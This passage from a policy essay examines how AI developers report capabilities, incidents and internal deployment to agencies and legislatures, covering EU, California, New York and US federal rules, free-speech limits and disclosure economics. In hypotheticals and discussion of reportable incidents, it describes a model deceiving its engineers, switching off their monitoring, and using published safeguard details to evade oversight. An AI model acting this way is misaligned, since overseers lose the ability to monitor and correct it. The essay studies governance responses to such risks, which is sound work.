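Information about development and deployment covers how the company built the model, its current and upcoming training runs, and how customers use its products, and goes only to government bodies. Information about risks and harms covers test results, incidents, near misses and evidence of dangerous abilities. Information about mitigations covers technical safeguards and internal controls, such as security standards and screening of staff and customers. Information about risks and mitigations goes to the government, other developers, and independent experts in universities and civil society.

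If a criminal used Northmere's model to break into a hospital's network, rival developers and outside experts would learn what the criminal got the model to do, but not the model's architecture, training methods, compute or data. Northmere could also limit the most dangerous details to particular government agencies. The version that rivals see might leave out Northmere's name to protect its reputation, although they could sometimes guess it from the tests described.

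Developers receive information only if they contribute it, a rule that Kolt and colleagues call reciprocity. The rule gives companies a reason to join a voluntary scheme and keeps those that don't contribute from benefiting. It would matter less under a legal duty to report, since every company above the threshold would have to contribute anyway, and it could even do some harm. If a start-up below the threshold had a model with the same flaw as Northmere's, it would miss the warning unless it had volunteered to report.

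Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. A new way of training a model to behave as intended is a safety measure, but it may also be a valuable commercial secret. They give worked lists for cybersecurity and biology instead of a precise rule. In the biology list, tests of general biological knowledge go only to the government, while tests of whether a model can explain how to make a pandemic pathogen also go to rival companies and outside experts. This looks backwards from a security point of view. The scheme restricts the first category mainly to protect trade secrets, which are not always the most dangerous information.

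This scheme has no separate place for legislators. A committee could do most of its work with the material on risks and mitigations plus a few totals about training runs, and would rarely need the details of a model's architecture.

Kolt and colleagues also warn that a duty to disclose test results may discourage some companies from testing rigorously, because a company that skips a test has no result to disclose. They suggest protecting developers from legal liability that arises from taking part. Requiring companies to report which important tests they did not run, and why, would also partly address the problem.

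### Models at work inside the company

Most researchers define internal deployment as use of a model that only its developer can access. Charnock and colleagues instead ask whether the model does "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes the company's own research, development or infrastructure, such as writing training code, generating training data or testing other models. A model that does this work counts even if customers can use it too. This seems right, because under the usual definition Northmere's model would drop out of the internal reports when it goes on sale in September, even though it might still be writing the code for its successor.

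They propose that companies disclose four kinds of information. The table gives examples, along with the main benefits and risks they identify.

| Category | What the company would disclose | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; benchmark scores; the share of internal computing they use | Outsiders can follow the pace of internal progress | Competitors learn about research strategy and may speed up |
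| Usage | The models' tasks; how long they run without human direction; how much of their work experts review | Outsiders can judge how far an error might spread | Competitors learn working methods; weak oversight attracts criticism |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other controls; attempts to defeat them; results of tests for misaligned behaviour | Outside experts can find weaknesses | Attackers can find them too |
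| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; how staff report problems; planned responses to worrying behaviour | Outsiders can see whether the company has prepared for misuse | Companies may avoid examining themselves closely, or point to rivals with weaker rules |

Charnock and colleagues worry that a misaligned model could use published details of safeguards to get around them. This is plausible because developers train models on huge amounts of public text, which could easily include a company's description of its monitoring.

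For most of these risks, Charnock and colleagues propose publishing a general summary and giving the details confidentially to regulators and trusted outsiders. That would protect most trade secrets. It would protect reputation less well, because they admit a regulator may still dislike what it reads. It also may not prevent a race. If Northmere reported publicly, even in a general summary, that it had moved half its computing power from customers to internal research, rivals might do the same. Charnock and colleagues would keep such figures out of public reports where a summary might make racing worse. A legislature could also ask the agency for a total across all developers.

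A company that can't disclose everything would start by answering four questions. What worrying behaviour does it watch for, and how will it respond? How do the abilities of its internal and public models differ? What safety measures apply to the internal models? And what proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is the best of the four because part of the answer is a number that legislators can compare from quarter to quarter. A company could answer the other three with paragraphs that barely change. Benchmark scores are also numbers, but they can quickly become less useful. Charnock and colleagues suggest RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests long programming tasks, but note that the best models may already be approaching the top of both scales.

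They recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of its internal models changes significantly. Their paper also draws on a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, to tie each report's length to how much the risk has grown. If the risk had grown little, the company would mostly confirm its previous report. This would spare legislators a lot of reading, but the company itself would judge how much the risk had grown.

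### The European Model Report

The most detailed reporting template now in use comes from the EU's General-Purpose AI *Code of Practice* (2025). It requires companies that sign it to produce a Safety and Security Model Report for each model with "systemic risk", the EU's term for the possible large-scale harms of the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The report goes to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Members of the European Parliament would have to rely on a summary, which the company publishes only where necessary.

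The report begins with the model's abilities, its training method and data, and how the company has used it, including to develop or test other models. The company must also explain how it wants the model to behave and which requests the model should refuse. Most information about compute goes in a separate documentation form, which the AI Office receives only if it asks.

The company then has to justify its decision to go ahead by explaining why the risks are acceptable, how much safety margin is left, who influenced the decision, and what foreseeable conditions would make its reasoning stop holding. Those conditions would be especially useful to a legislator. If Northmere wrote that the risk was acceptable as long as its model could complete no more than half of a set of hacking exercises, and the model later completed 60 percent, even a legislator with no expertise could ask why it was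 still on sale.

The company must then provide all relevant test results, explain how it ran and scored the tests, and compare the scores with human performance where possible. It must describe the risk both with safeguards in place and with the model performing to its full ability. If no independent evaluator took part, the company must justify that.

The report must also include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random selection prevents the company from picking flattering examples, but five can easily miss rare behavior. If a model does something dangerous in one in 100 attempts, the chance that five random examples all look harmless is 0.99^5, or about 95 percent.

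Finally, the company describes how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including how it will use other AI systems to help. It also reports any developments that change the wider risk, such as a technique that makes it easier to spread training across many sites, which could make large runs harder to spot.

The report is due by the time the company puts the model on the EU market. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, but it must immediately explain why it is going ahead and describe any changes to the wider risk. The company may redact only what national security laws require. In Northmere's case, the AI Office would get the report in September and learn then what the engineers had been doing with the model since June.

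The company has to update the report when something seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, such as a serious incident, a near miss or a new ability. It has to send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of the update. The company also has to update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or the model meets the Code's test for being as safe as an earlier one. Six months is a long gap at the current pace of progress, so the updates after specific events matter more than the regular ones.

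Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, which reads these reports, has also been able to demand information and access to models and to order a recall. The template would work just as well for a recipient without those powers.

### The same entry, written twice

Imagine that Northmere has to report on its new model's hacking ability. Its first draft reads:

> Northmere rigorously evaluated the model's cyber capabilities in line with industry best practice. The model performs better in some areas, but our safeguards are robust and we consider the remaining risk acceptable.

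Every word of this could be true. It could also describe almost any model from any company in any year. After a complaint from the agency, Northmere tries again:

> We gave the model ten attempts at each of 40 simulated network break-ins, after removing its training to refuse such requests. It completed 14 at least once. Our previous model completed 6 of the 40 under the same conditions. Six of the 26 failures involved crashes in our testing software, so the true figure could be as high as 20. We did not test the model against defenders who were responding in real time.

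A legislator can do much more with the second version. The score of 14 out of 40 gives a rough idea of the model's ability. The test method shows that this is what the model could do for someone who had stolen the weights and removed its refusals, whereas an ordinary customer would probably get less. The comparison shows that the success rate rose from 15 percent to 35 percent between models. The legislator also learns that the increase might be larger still, and can ask when Northmere will run the missing test.

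The entry is still limited by its small sample of forty exercises. If they were chosen at random from all the break-ins a criminal might attempt, the model's overall success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 50 percent. Northmere also chose the exercises itself, so it could switch to harder ones next year and report a lower score. A template that required companies to repeat part of last year's test would make that more difficult.

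The first version is also mostly opinion ("rigorous", "robust", "acceptable"), while the second is mostly fact, and that difference matters in American courts.

### What an American government can make a company say

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, including the freedom not to speak, and companies have some of this protection. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026) that a disclosure law's chances in court depend heavily on which of three standards a judge applies.

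Most disclosure laws pass the most lenient test, which comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. The *Zauderer* test allows a government to require a business to disclose information in a commercial setting if the information is purely factual and uncontroversial, and if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial government interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

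The *Central Hudson* case set a stricter test for commercial speech. The government must show that it has a substantial interest, that the law directly advances it, and that the law is no more extensive than necessary. If the speech isn't commercial, a judge will usually apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. It requires a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it.

Since 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down California's required notices for crisis pregnancy centres, companies have argued more successfully that a disclosure is controversial. Judges have blocked cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. Scientists disagree at least as much about catastrophic risk from AI, so a law requiring developers to warn the public of a coming catastrophe would be easy to challenge in court.

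*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) shows how a reporting duty can fail in court. A California law required social media companies to report how they moderated content in categories the state had chosen, such as hate speech and misinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied strict scrutiny and blocked those requirements because companies would have to address politically contested topics in the state's terms. The court suggested that a law could require companies to disclose their existing policies.

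In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, another 2024 case, the same court blocked a duty to report on the risks that online products posed to children. Sokhansanj and Arnold say the court objected to making businesses "opine on" the risk of children seeing harmful content. A duty to assess whether a model poses a catastrophic risk looks uncomfortably similar, though a court would not necessarily block it. In 2023 a federal appeals court rejected a free-speech objection to a financial rule that made companies explain why they were buying back their own shares, although it struck the rule down on other grounds. A requirement to "state how many of these 40 exercises the model completed" is much easier to defend than one to "state whether the model is acceptably safe", and requirements to report compute, dates and the location of data centres are easier still.

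The main test of these ideas for AI is xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013. The law requires developers to publish general summaries of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. It does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). xAI, which makes the Grok models, claims that the law compels it to speak and violates the Fifth Amendment by making it reveal trade secrets, as Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*.

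In March 2026 a federal district judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block the law while the case continued. According to the extract from his order in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, he found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. But he applied *Central Hudson* instead of *Zauderer*, because the Supreme Court has used *Zauderer* only against misleading advertising. He thought it was too early to say whether the law demanded more than necessary, and warned that xAI might still win.

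xAI appealed. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief in support of transparency that the institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed in July. At the hearing on 18 November, the Ninth Circuit judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and brought up recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. Popular AI reported that the court had not published a decision by 28 November. Judges' questions are an unreliable guide to their rulings, and even a win for California would settle only whether the law stays in force during the lawsuit.

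AB 2013 concerns public statements, but defenders of a reporting duty can reply that a company filing a confidential report with an agency doesn't have to tell its customers anything. Governments routinely collect information this way, through tax returns for example, and few people consider a tax return forced speech.

This reply helps, but the First Amendment can still apply to confidential reports. The reports in *NetChoice v. Bonta* were confidential too, and the Ninth Circuit held that the amendment covered them because the state was still making businesses write down opinions. Confidentiality probably helps more when the contents are factual. It lets a government argue that it got what it needed without forcing anyone to make a public statement, which bears on whether the law goes further than necessary. It also keeps trade secrets from competitors. Some of that advantage disappears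 if the recipient publishes the company's words. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the companies were to file their reports with California's attorney general, who would have put them online.

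## How reports reach legislators, and what is withheld on the way

A report can go straight to the legislature or through an agency. The route determines how soon legislators hear of a problem, and often whether they ever learn which company had it. An agency can summarise the reports it collects or alert legislators when one is serious enough.

### Filing with the legislature

None of the AI laws and bills described so far requires developers to file reports with a legislature. Lobbyists in Washington have filed reports with Congress for thirty years under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. The Act is a fair precedent for AI reporting because it gives Congress no power to approve or refuse lobbying.

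A lobbying firm has to register with the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House for each client from whom it expects to earn more than $3,500 in a quarter. Every quarter it reports the client's name, the lobbyists who did the work, the issues they lobbied on, the chambers and agencies they approached, and the money involved. Twice a year the firm and its lobbyists also report their political contributions. Anyone can read the reports online.

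If a report doesn't arrive, the Secretary and the Clerk write to the lobbyist. If they get no proper response within 60 days, they refer the case to the US Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia, which prosecutes federal offences in the capital. The prosecutors tell the lobbyist what is missing. If they hear nothing for another 60 days, they decide whether to bring a civil or criminal case. Congress therefore collects the reports but relies on the executive branch to punish anyone who doesn't file.

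The Act also has the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's own auditor, check compliance every year. For *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), GAO took a random sample of 101 of the 71,497 quarterly reports and asked the lobbyists for supporting documents. They could document their income or expenses for an estimated 94 percent of reports, all the listed subjects for 87 percent, and all the listed individual lobbyists for 80 percent. Those are good results, given that the law doesn't require lobbyists to keep such documents. Of the 95 lobbyists GAO asked, 85 found the reports very or somewhat easy to complete.

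Other parts of the reports were less reliable. About 22 percent may have failed to disclose a lobbyist's earlier government job, and 7 percent of the contribution reports left out at least one contribution. GAO found the missing contributions by comparing the reports with a separate Federal Election Commission database. An auditor could not check Northmere's dangerous-capability tests this way because no separate database of such tests exists.

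Enforcement is weaker than compliance. For the filing years 2016 to 2025, the prosecutors received 12,391 referrals, and by December 2025 lobbyists had filed the missing reports in about 46 percent of cases. Many of the unresolved cases concern people who no longer work for the firm, so the figure doesn't mean that thousands of active lobbyists are defying the law. But officials reported no civil or criminal action under the Act in 2025. One full-time coordinator and three part-time paralegals were assigned to work on the Act, with lawyers as needed, although officials told GAO this was enough.

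GAO also starts its audit from the reports that lobbyists filed, because the Act doesn't ask it to look for people who should have registered but never did. A similar audit of AI developers would miss a company that had wrongly decided it was below the threshold, though a large data centre would be harder to hide than a lobbyist's meetings.

There are so few AI developers that an official could notice a missing report on the day it was due. But the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate handle public reports about lobbying, so they have never needed the secure archive and technical specialists that AI reports would require.

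Direct filing still has a large advantage because no official can delay or soften the company's words. A legislature could get much of that advantage from a short filing that gave a committee the company's name, the dates and a plain account of what happened, while the technical details went to an agency.

### An agency that summarises: California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it (statute text on CounselStack). On the form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Large developers also send the office confidential quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use.

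The office sends the Legislature an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed since the previous report. The office must leave out anything that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in an official list of the reports that agencies owe, gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date. In August 2026 the entry showed no report filed. Unless the office has filed early since then, legislators have had no report in the law's first year.

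The annual report does not have to cover the summaries about internal use. The statute separately allows the office or the Attorney General to send the Legislature individual incident reports and whistleblowers' reports, after they "strongly consider" the risks to secrets and security, but this permission does not include the summaries either. The summaries are the only regular information California collects about models used inside the companies, and this part of the law provides no way for them to reach the legislators who might need to change it. A committee could ask for them, but the office must restrict access to personnel with a specific need to know.

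The Attorney General must begin publishing a separate annual summary of whistleblowers' reports by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. An earlier version of SB 53 would have put incidents and whistleblowers' reports into a single anonymised summary, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Because the summaries are now separate and anonymous, a legislator can't tell whether an employee's complaint and a company's incident report concern the same event, or whether the company failed to report the event that worried its staff.

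The annual report could also cover fewer incidents over time. The office may designate a federal law as equivalent to California's incident rules, and a developer that follows the federal law then counts as complying with the state's, even if the federal law requires no report to California. The state office, and therefore the Legislature, could then receive no incident reports even if incidents continued as before.

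### New York's version

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, requires a developer that complies through a federal law to send the state a copy of each incident report when it sends the original to the federal government. Governor Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

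Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The reports go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, and large developers also send it a summary of their internal-use assessments every three months. From January 2028 the office must produce an annual report for the governor and eight legislators: the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and the chair and ranking member (the senior minority-party member) of one technology committee in each chamber.

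Information about incidents will again be anonymous and aggregated. But the office can add anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, and it can recommend changes to the law. It could therefore tell legislators in general terms what it has learned from the internal-use summaries. It may also forward those summaries and incident reports to "other governmental entities". That provision doesn't mention the legislature, though a committee chair could reasonably claim to be covered.

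In September 2026 Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. By late November the state had opened a registration portal, and its guidance made the internal-use summaries due within 30 days after each calendar quarter, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help the office review developers' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The centre's help could also matter for the annual report, because whoever writes a summary decides which technical facts to keep.

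Both states also exclude some events before anyone writes a summary. Under New York's definition, theft of a model's weights or loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer can count without an injury, but only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum finds that the state laws generally require actual harm, whereas the federal discussion draft of June 2026 did not. If a foreign government stole Northmere's weights and nobody was hurt, the office could truthfully report a year with no incidents. If New York's office learned of the theft, it could still mention it under its broader heading.

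State legislators could lose even these reports. The June draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and the Future of Privacy Forum expected the largest effect on laws like SB 53 and RAISE. Incident reports would then have gone to a centre in the Department of Commerce, and legislators in California and New York would have had to ask the federal government about incidents in their own states.

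### An agency that alerts

Of these proposals, Representative Moran's bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), comes closest to informing legislators of a danger while it is still going on. A developer has seven days to report to the Secretary of Commerce, starting when it knows, or reasonably believes, that "reportable activity" has occurred. The Secretary then has 48 hours to tell congressional leaders, but this deadline applies only if the report presents an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

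An activity can be reportable even if nobody is hurt. The list includes a model's attempts to evade human oversight, theft of model weights, attempted theft that had a credible chance of success, and abilities that could seriously help someone attack infrastructure or build a weapon. It also covers evidence that a model can, unprompted, greatly speed up AI research, if the developer believes this could have serious security implications. Near misses count when only luck prevented serious harm, but a developer would not have to report one if its safeguards worked as intended. This seems a sensible way to limit paperwork, although legislators would hear less about how often the safeguards were needed.

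The most serious cases should reach Congress in less than nine days, because the bill would require the Commerce Department to mandate "expedited reporting" of anything that presents an imminent or ongoing risk. The department would set the exact deadline and would have 180 days to decide which developers and models the law covers.

The bill's rule for less urgent reports is confusingly drafted. It gives the Secretary 30 days to inform Congress of "any report submitted under paragraph (2)". In that part of the bill, paragraph (2) covers supplemental reports, which developers send as they learn more. Under a literal reading, a first report describing a serious but not imminent danger would not go to Congress until the developer updated it. The sponsors probably meant the paragraph (2) in an earlier subsection, which lists the reportable activities, and Congress could fix the reference with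 a few words.

The notices would go to ten people. Five are in the House: the Speaker, the Minority Leader, and the chairs of the Science, Energy and Commerce, and Intelligence committees. The other five are in the Senate: the Majority and Minority Leaders and the chairs of the Commerce, Energy and Intelligence committees. All the chairs belong to the majority party, so only two of the ten come from the minority. When Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, eight of the ten would be Democrats. New York's inclusion of ranking members is better, because a party that controls both Congress and the White House may not want to publicise a failure on its own watch.

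The Secretary must "inform" these people of each report, which could mean a letter or a telephone call. The bill does not require Commerce to hand over the developer's original report. A chair who wanted it would have to ask, and the department could dispute the request while the danger continued.

The bill also limits what governments can do with the information. Except to enforce the reporting duty itself, nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it. No federal, state or local government could use the information "to regulate" that developer or bring an enforcement action against it, although agencies could still act to prevent a risk to national security or public safety. These limits are presumably meant to make companies candid. A broad reading of "to regulate" might include passing a law. The restriction could hardly bind Congress, since a later statute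 overrides an earlier one, but a state legislature that based a law on a report from Commerce might have to defend its use of that report in court.

### The European line

In the European Union, the legislature has less direct access to developers' reports. Developers of the most capable models send the Model Reports described above, along with reports of serious incidents, to the Commission's AI Office. Article 112 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to send evaluations to the European Parliament and to the Council, which represents the member governments. The Commission must check each year whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses need changing. It must also evaluate the AI Office by August 2028 and review the Act as a whole by August 2029, then every four years.

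None of these evaluations has to describe a particular company's model or incident. They also come so slowly that a member of Parliament elected in 2024 could serve the full five-year term, which ends in July 2029, without seeing the first general review. Members can put questions to the Commission, but it is difficult to ask about an incident they don't know happened.

### The same incident by different routes

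Suppose that on 10 July 2027 Northmere discovers that a model in internal use deceived its engineers and switched off part of their monitoring. Assume that the incident meets the definition in each American law or bill, and that Northmere takes all the time it is allowed. The last row of the table uses the Lobbying Disclosure Act's timetable, under which quarterly reports are due 20 days after the quarter ends.

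| Route | Who hears first | When legislators hear | What legislators get |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Office of Emergency Services, by 25 July | January 2028 | Anonymised totals |
| RAISE (New York) | Department of Financial Services, by 13 July | January 2028 | Anonymised totals, and anything else the office thinks relevant |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, if the danger is imminent or ongoing | Department of Commerce, by 17 July or sooner | 19 July or sooner | Notice to ten members of Congress |
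| AI Incident Reporting Act, otherwise | Department of Commerce, by 17 July | 16 August, if the 30-day rule covers first reports | Notice to ten members of Congress |
| Direct filing on the lobbying timetable | Congress, by 20 October | 20 October | The company's own report |

Companies in New York must report an incident to an official within 72 hours, twelve days sooner than in California. Legislators in both states still wait until January unless an official chooses to tell them earlier. A legislature that wants to act on an incident should set a deadline for the agency to pass on the report, as well as for the company to file it.

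Direct filing is slower than an alert only because the lobbying timetable is quarterly. If Northmere had to send its incident report to a committee on the same day as to the agency, the committee would also have it in July.

### What aggregation costs

Perhaps five companies are large enough that they must file every report. With so few, legislators either learn very little from an anonymous total or can work out which companies are behind it.

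Suppose California's office reports that there were four critical safety incidents in a year and adds nothing else. One company might have had all four, or four companies might have had one each. The number of ways to divide *k* incidents among *n* companies is

C(k + n − 1, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. With four incidents and five companies, that is C(8, 4) = 70. Legislators would want to respond differently to some of the 70. Four incidents at one company suggest that its managers are careless and that the Attorney General should take a look at them. One incident at each of four companies suggests a weakness in how the whole industry works, which may need a new law.

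Adding detail to the summary helps, but it soon reveals which company the summary describes. Three yes-or-no facts can distinguish up to 2^3 = 8 companies, so three well-chosen facts can identify one of five. If the summary mentions that the developer publishes its models' weights, owns its data centres and released a new model in the spring, a reader who follows the industry can probably name the company. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, the New York office will publish the names of the companies that file, so a reader there would also have a list of candidates.

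Competitors can learn still more by subtraction. If only two developers reported incidents and the total was four, a developer that had reported one would know that the other had reported three. Statistical agencies commonly withhold figures drawn from fewer than three businesses for this reason. If California's office followed that rule and sorted its four incidents by type, it would probably have to leave most of the table blank.

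Aggregation works much better with a large population. GAO can alert Congress to a real problem by saying that 22 percent of lobbying reports may omit a former government job, and because there are more than 70,000 reports, the percentage doesn't identify any filer.

An agency could give each developer a fixed code letter, so that legislators could see whether Company B had all four incidents. That would be more useful than a total, but readers would identify Company B as facts about it built up over the years. With so few companies to cover, legislators must either hear the names in confidence or hear very little. It seems better to tell a few legislators from both parties the names and give the public only totals. The agency could publish a fuller account once the company had fixed the fault.

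### Ways of keeping a secret

The laws protect trade secrets and security information differently depending on who is reading. SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The New York State Senate text has the same rule. It also requires the developer to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the full version for five years. A legislator reading the published document would at least know that something was missing and that a complete copy existed.

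Public-records laws let anyone ask an agency for its documents, so reports that companies file in confidence need exemptions. California exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports from its Public Records Act. New York exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from its equivalent law. Incident reports and summaries stay exempt there if the office forwards them to another part of government. Moran's bill would exempt developers' reports from the federal Freedom of Information Act and from state and local disclosure laws.

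Agencies can use an exemption of this kind to refuse journalists and competitors, but the Freedom of Information Act gives them no authority to withhold information from Congress. The Justice Department has long interpreted this to cover requests from committees and their chairs, but not from individual members. So a chair could ask Commerce for Northmere's report, while a new member of the minority party might get no more than an ordinary citizen would.

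Agencies can also brief a committee in a closed session, without the public or press. Members can ask questions and get fuller answers than a summary would give them. But they may have to leave the papers behind, and they can't easily check what they heard with an outside expert, which is a serious handicap because few of them know the subject well. The secrecy also makes the briefing hard to use, because members can't cite what they heard as evidence for a bill in open debate.

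A federal agency can write a public report and put the most sensitive material in a classified annex. Members of Congress don't need a security clearance to read classified documents, but their staff do, so a member may have to read a technical annex without the adviser who understands it. Classification is meant to protect national security. Details of how a thief could reach Northmere's weights might qualify, but a training method would not qualify just because it was profitable. States can't classify information under the federal system, so a California legislative committee would have to rely on state confidentiality rules.

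### The fear of leaks

Companies have reason to worry that a legislator will disclose what they report. The US Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress from lawsuits and prosecution over what they say in their legislative work. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel called a subcommittee meeting and read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the clause protected Gravel and his aide for what they did at the meeting, but not for arranging to have a private publisher print the papers. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), the Court allowed a scientist to sue a senator over statements in a press release and newsletters.

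So Northmere could not sue a representative for reading its incident report into the record on the House floor, even if the report contained trade secrets. The House could reprimand her, take away her committee seat or, with a two-thirds vote, expel her. If she or her staff emailed the report to a reporter, the clause would probably not protect them, but Northmere would have to find out who sent it before it could sue.

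Moran's bill does little to reassure companies on this point. Its confidentiality rules would also apply to any other agency that received the information, but the bill uses a definition of "agency" from federal law that excludes Congress. It also sets no rules for how the ten recipients store the information or whom they may tell.

The companies' fear is partly justified. A rival could copy a leaked training method, and a hacker could use a leaked account of a security flaw. Even if nobody leaks a report, hackers could steal it. In 2016 hackers broke into the filing system of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, and took companies' results before publication. Traders used the results to make more than $4 million, the SEC alleged in 2019. The SEC is an agency, so this risk applies to reporting to any part of government, not only to legislatures.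 It is a reason to keep the most dangerous details out of reports, or to let officials inspect those details at the company's offices.

Legislators rarely need the details that companies want to keep from rivals and hackers. To decide whether to change the law, a committee needs to know which company had the incident, when it happened, what the model did (in plain terms), whether the safeguards worked and whether the company has fixed the problem. If this information leaked, Northmere would be embarrassed and its investors might be annoyed, but no competitor could use it to build a better model. Congress already oversees intelligence agencies whose secrets are at least as dangerous, and although some of those secrets have leaked, few people think Congress should stop requesting them.

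This reply works only if someone other than the company decides which information is a trade secret and which is merely embarrassing. Northmere would be tempted to call the failure of its monitoring a trade secret, and an agency that had approved of Northmere's safety framework might be inclined to agree. A law could have the agency decide first, and give the committee's chair and ranking member a right to see anything the agency withheld, in a reading room where they could bring an adviser but not take copies.

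## How false, late and empty reports are prevented

A developer that discovers something alarming has reasons to lie about it, delay reporting it, or describe it so vaguely that nobody could call the description false. Economists have studied such problems since the early 1980s, mostly among sellers and investors. Their results give a fairly good idea of which reporting rules would work on an AI company and which would only produce uninformative reports.

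### When silence gives a company away

Imagine that a reliable test scores every frontier model for safety from 0 to 100, and that scores fall evenly across the scale. Only the developer sees its score. It can publish the score or keep quiet, but it can't fake it. If every developer kept quiet, readers would assume that each had the average score of 50, so any developer above 50 would gain by publishing. Readers would then know that the silent developers were all below 50, with an average of 25, so everyone above 25 would publish too. This continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has no reason to publish.

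Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, and economists call the process unravelling. It works only if outsiders can verify what the company publishes and know that the company has something to publish. If it worked perfectly, a legislature would hardly need a reporting law, because it could assume that a silent company was hiding bad news.

With AI, outsiders often don't know whether a developer ran a particular test. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this lets companies hide bad news. Suppose a quarter of developers never ran the safety test and nobody can tell which ones. Silence no longer implies a terrible score, so a developer with a bad result can pass for one with no result. If a share *q* of developers never tested, those that did will keep quiet whenever they score below

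100 × √q / (1 + √q).

With *q* at 0.25, the cut-off is 33. A quarter of all developers hide a score and another quarter never tested, so half of those that report no score are concealing a bad result. The hidden scores average about 17 and the untested models average 50, so a reader guesses 33 when a developer reports no score. If only 4 percent of developers could plausibly have skipped the test, the cut-off would fall to about 17. A legislature can therefore get many bad results disclosed just by making it hard to claim that there was no test.

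Many statements about AI safety are impossible to check. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel found in 1982 that such statements carry less information the more the speaker's interests differ from the listener's. Suppose officials can't verify Northmere's score, and the company wants them to act as if its AI model were 10 points safer than it is. In the simplest version of Crawford and Sobel's analysis, Northmere can credibly tell officials only whether the score is above or below 30. They would ignore a more precise claim because Northmere would always exaggerate. If Northmere wanted them to act as if the model were 25 points safer than it is, it couldn't credibly tell them anything about the score.

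### What a check adds

Suppose 10 percent of frontier developers have a serious hazard in their latest model, and every developer reports "safe". A legislator who reads Northmere's report should still think there is a 10 percent chance that Northmere's model has a serious hazard, since Northmere would have reported "safe" either way.

Now suppose that inspections expose 70 percent of the false reports. Out of 100 developers, 90 are safe and report truthfully. Ten have a hazard, and inspectors catch seven of them, which leaves three with a clean report they don't deserve. The probability of a hazard behind a clean report is now

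0.03 / (0.90 + 0.03) = 0.03 / 0.93,

or about 3 percent. The report uses the same word as before, but it now tells the legislator something.

A 3 percent risk per company adds up across an industry. If five developers all pass inspection and their risks are independent, there is still about a 15 percent chance that at least one has a serious hazard. Without inspections, the chance would be 41 percent.

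Inspectors can also raise false alarms. If they wrongly flag 5 percent of safe developers, they will flag 4.5 safe developers for every 7 dangerous ones, so nearly four in ten flags will be mistaken. A legislature should probably look again before treating a flag as proof. Nobody knows whether 70 percent is realistic for AI, because no government has yet run such inspections regularly.

### What a lie costs

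The calculation so far assumes that companies lie regardless of the inspections. Many would stop if lying cost them enough. For a company that cares only about money, concealment pays when

gain from concealment > chance of detection × penalty.

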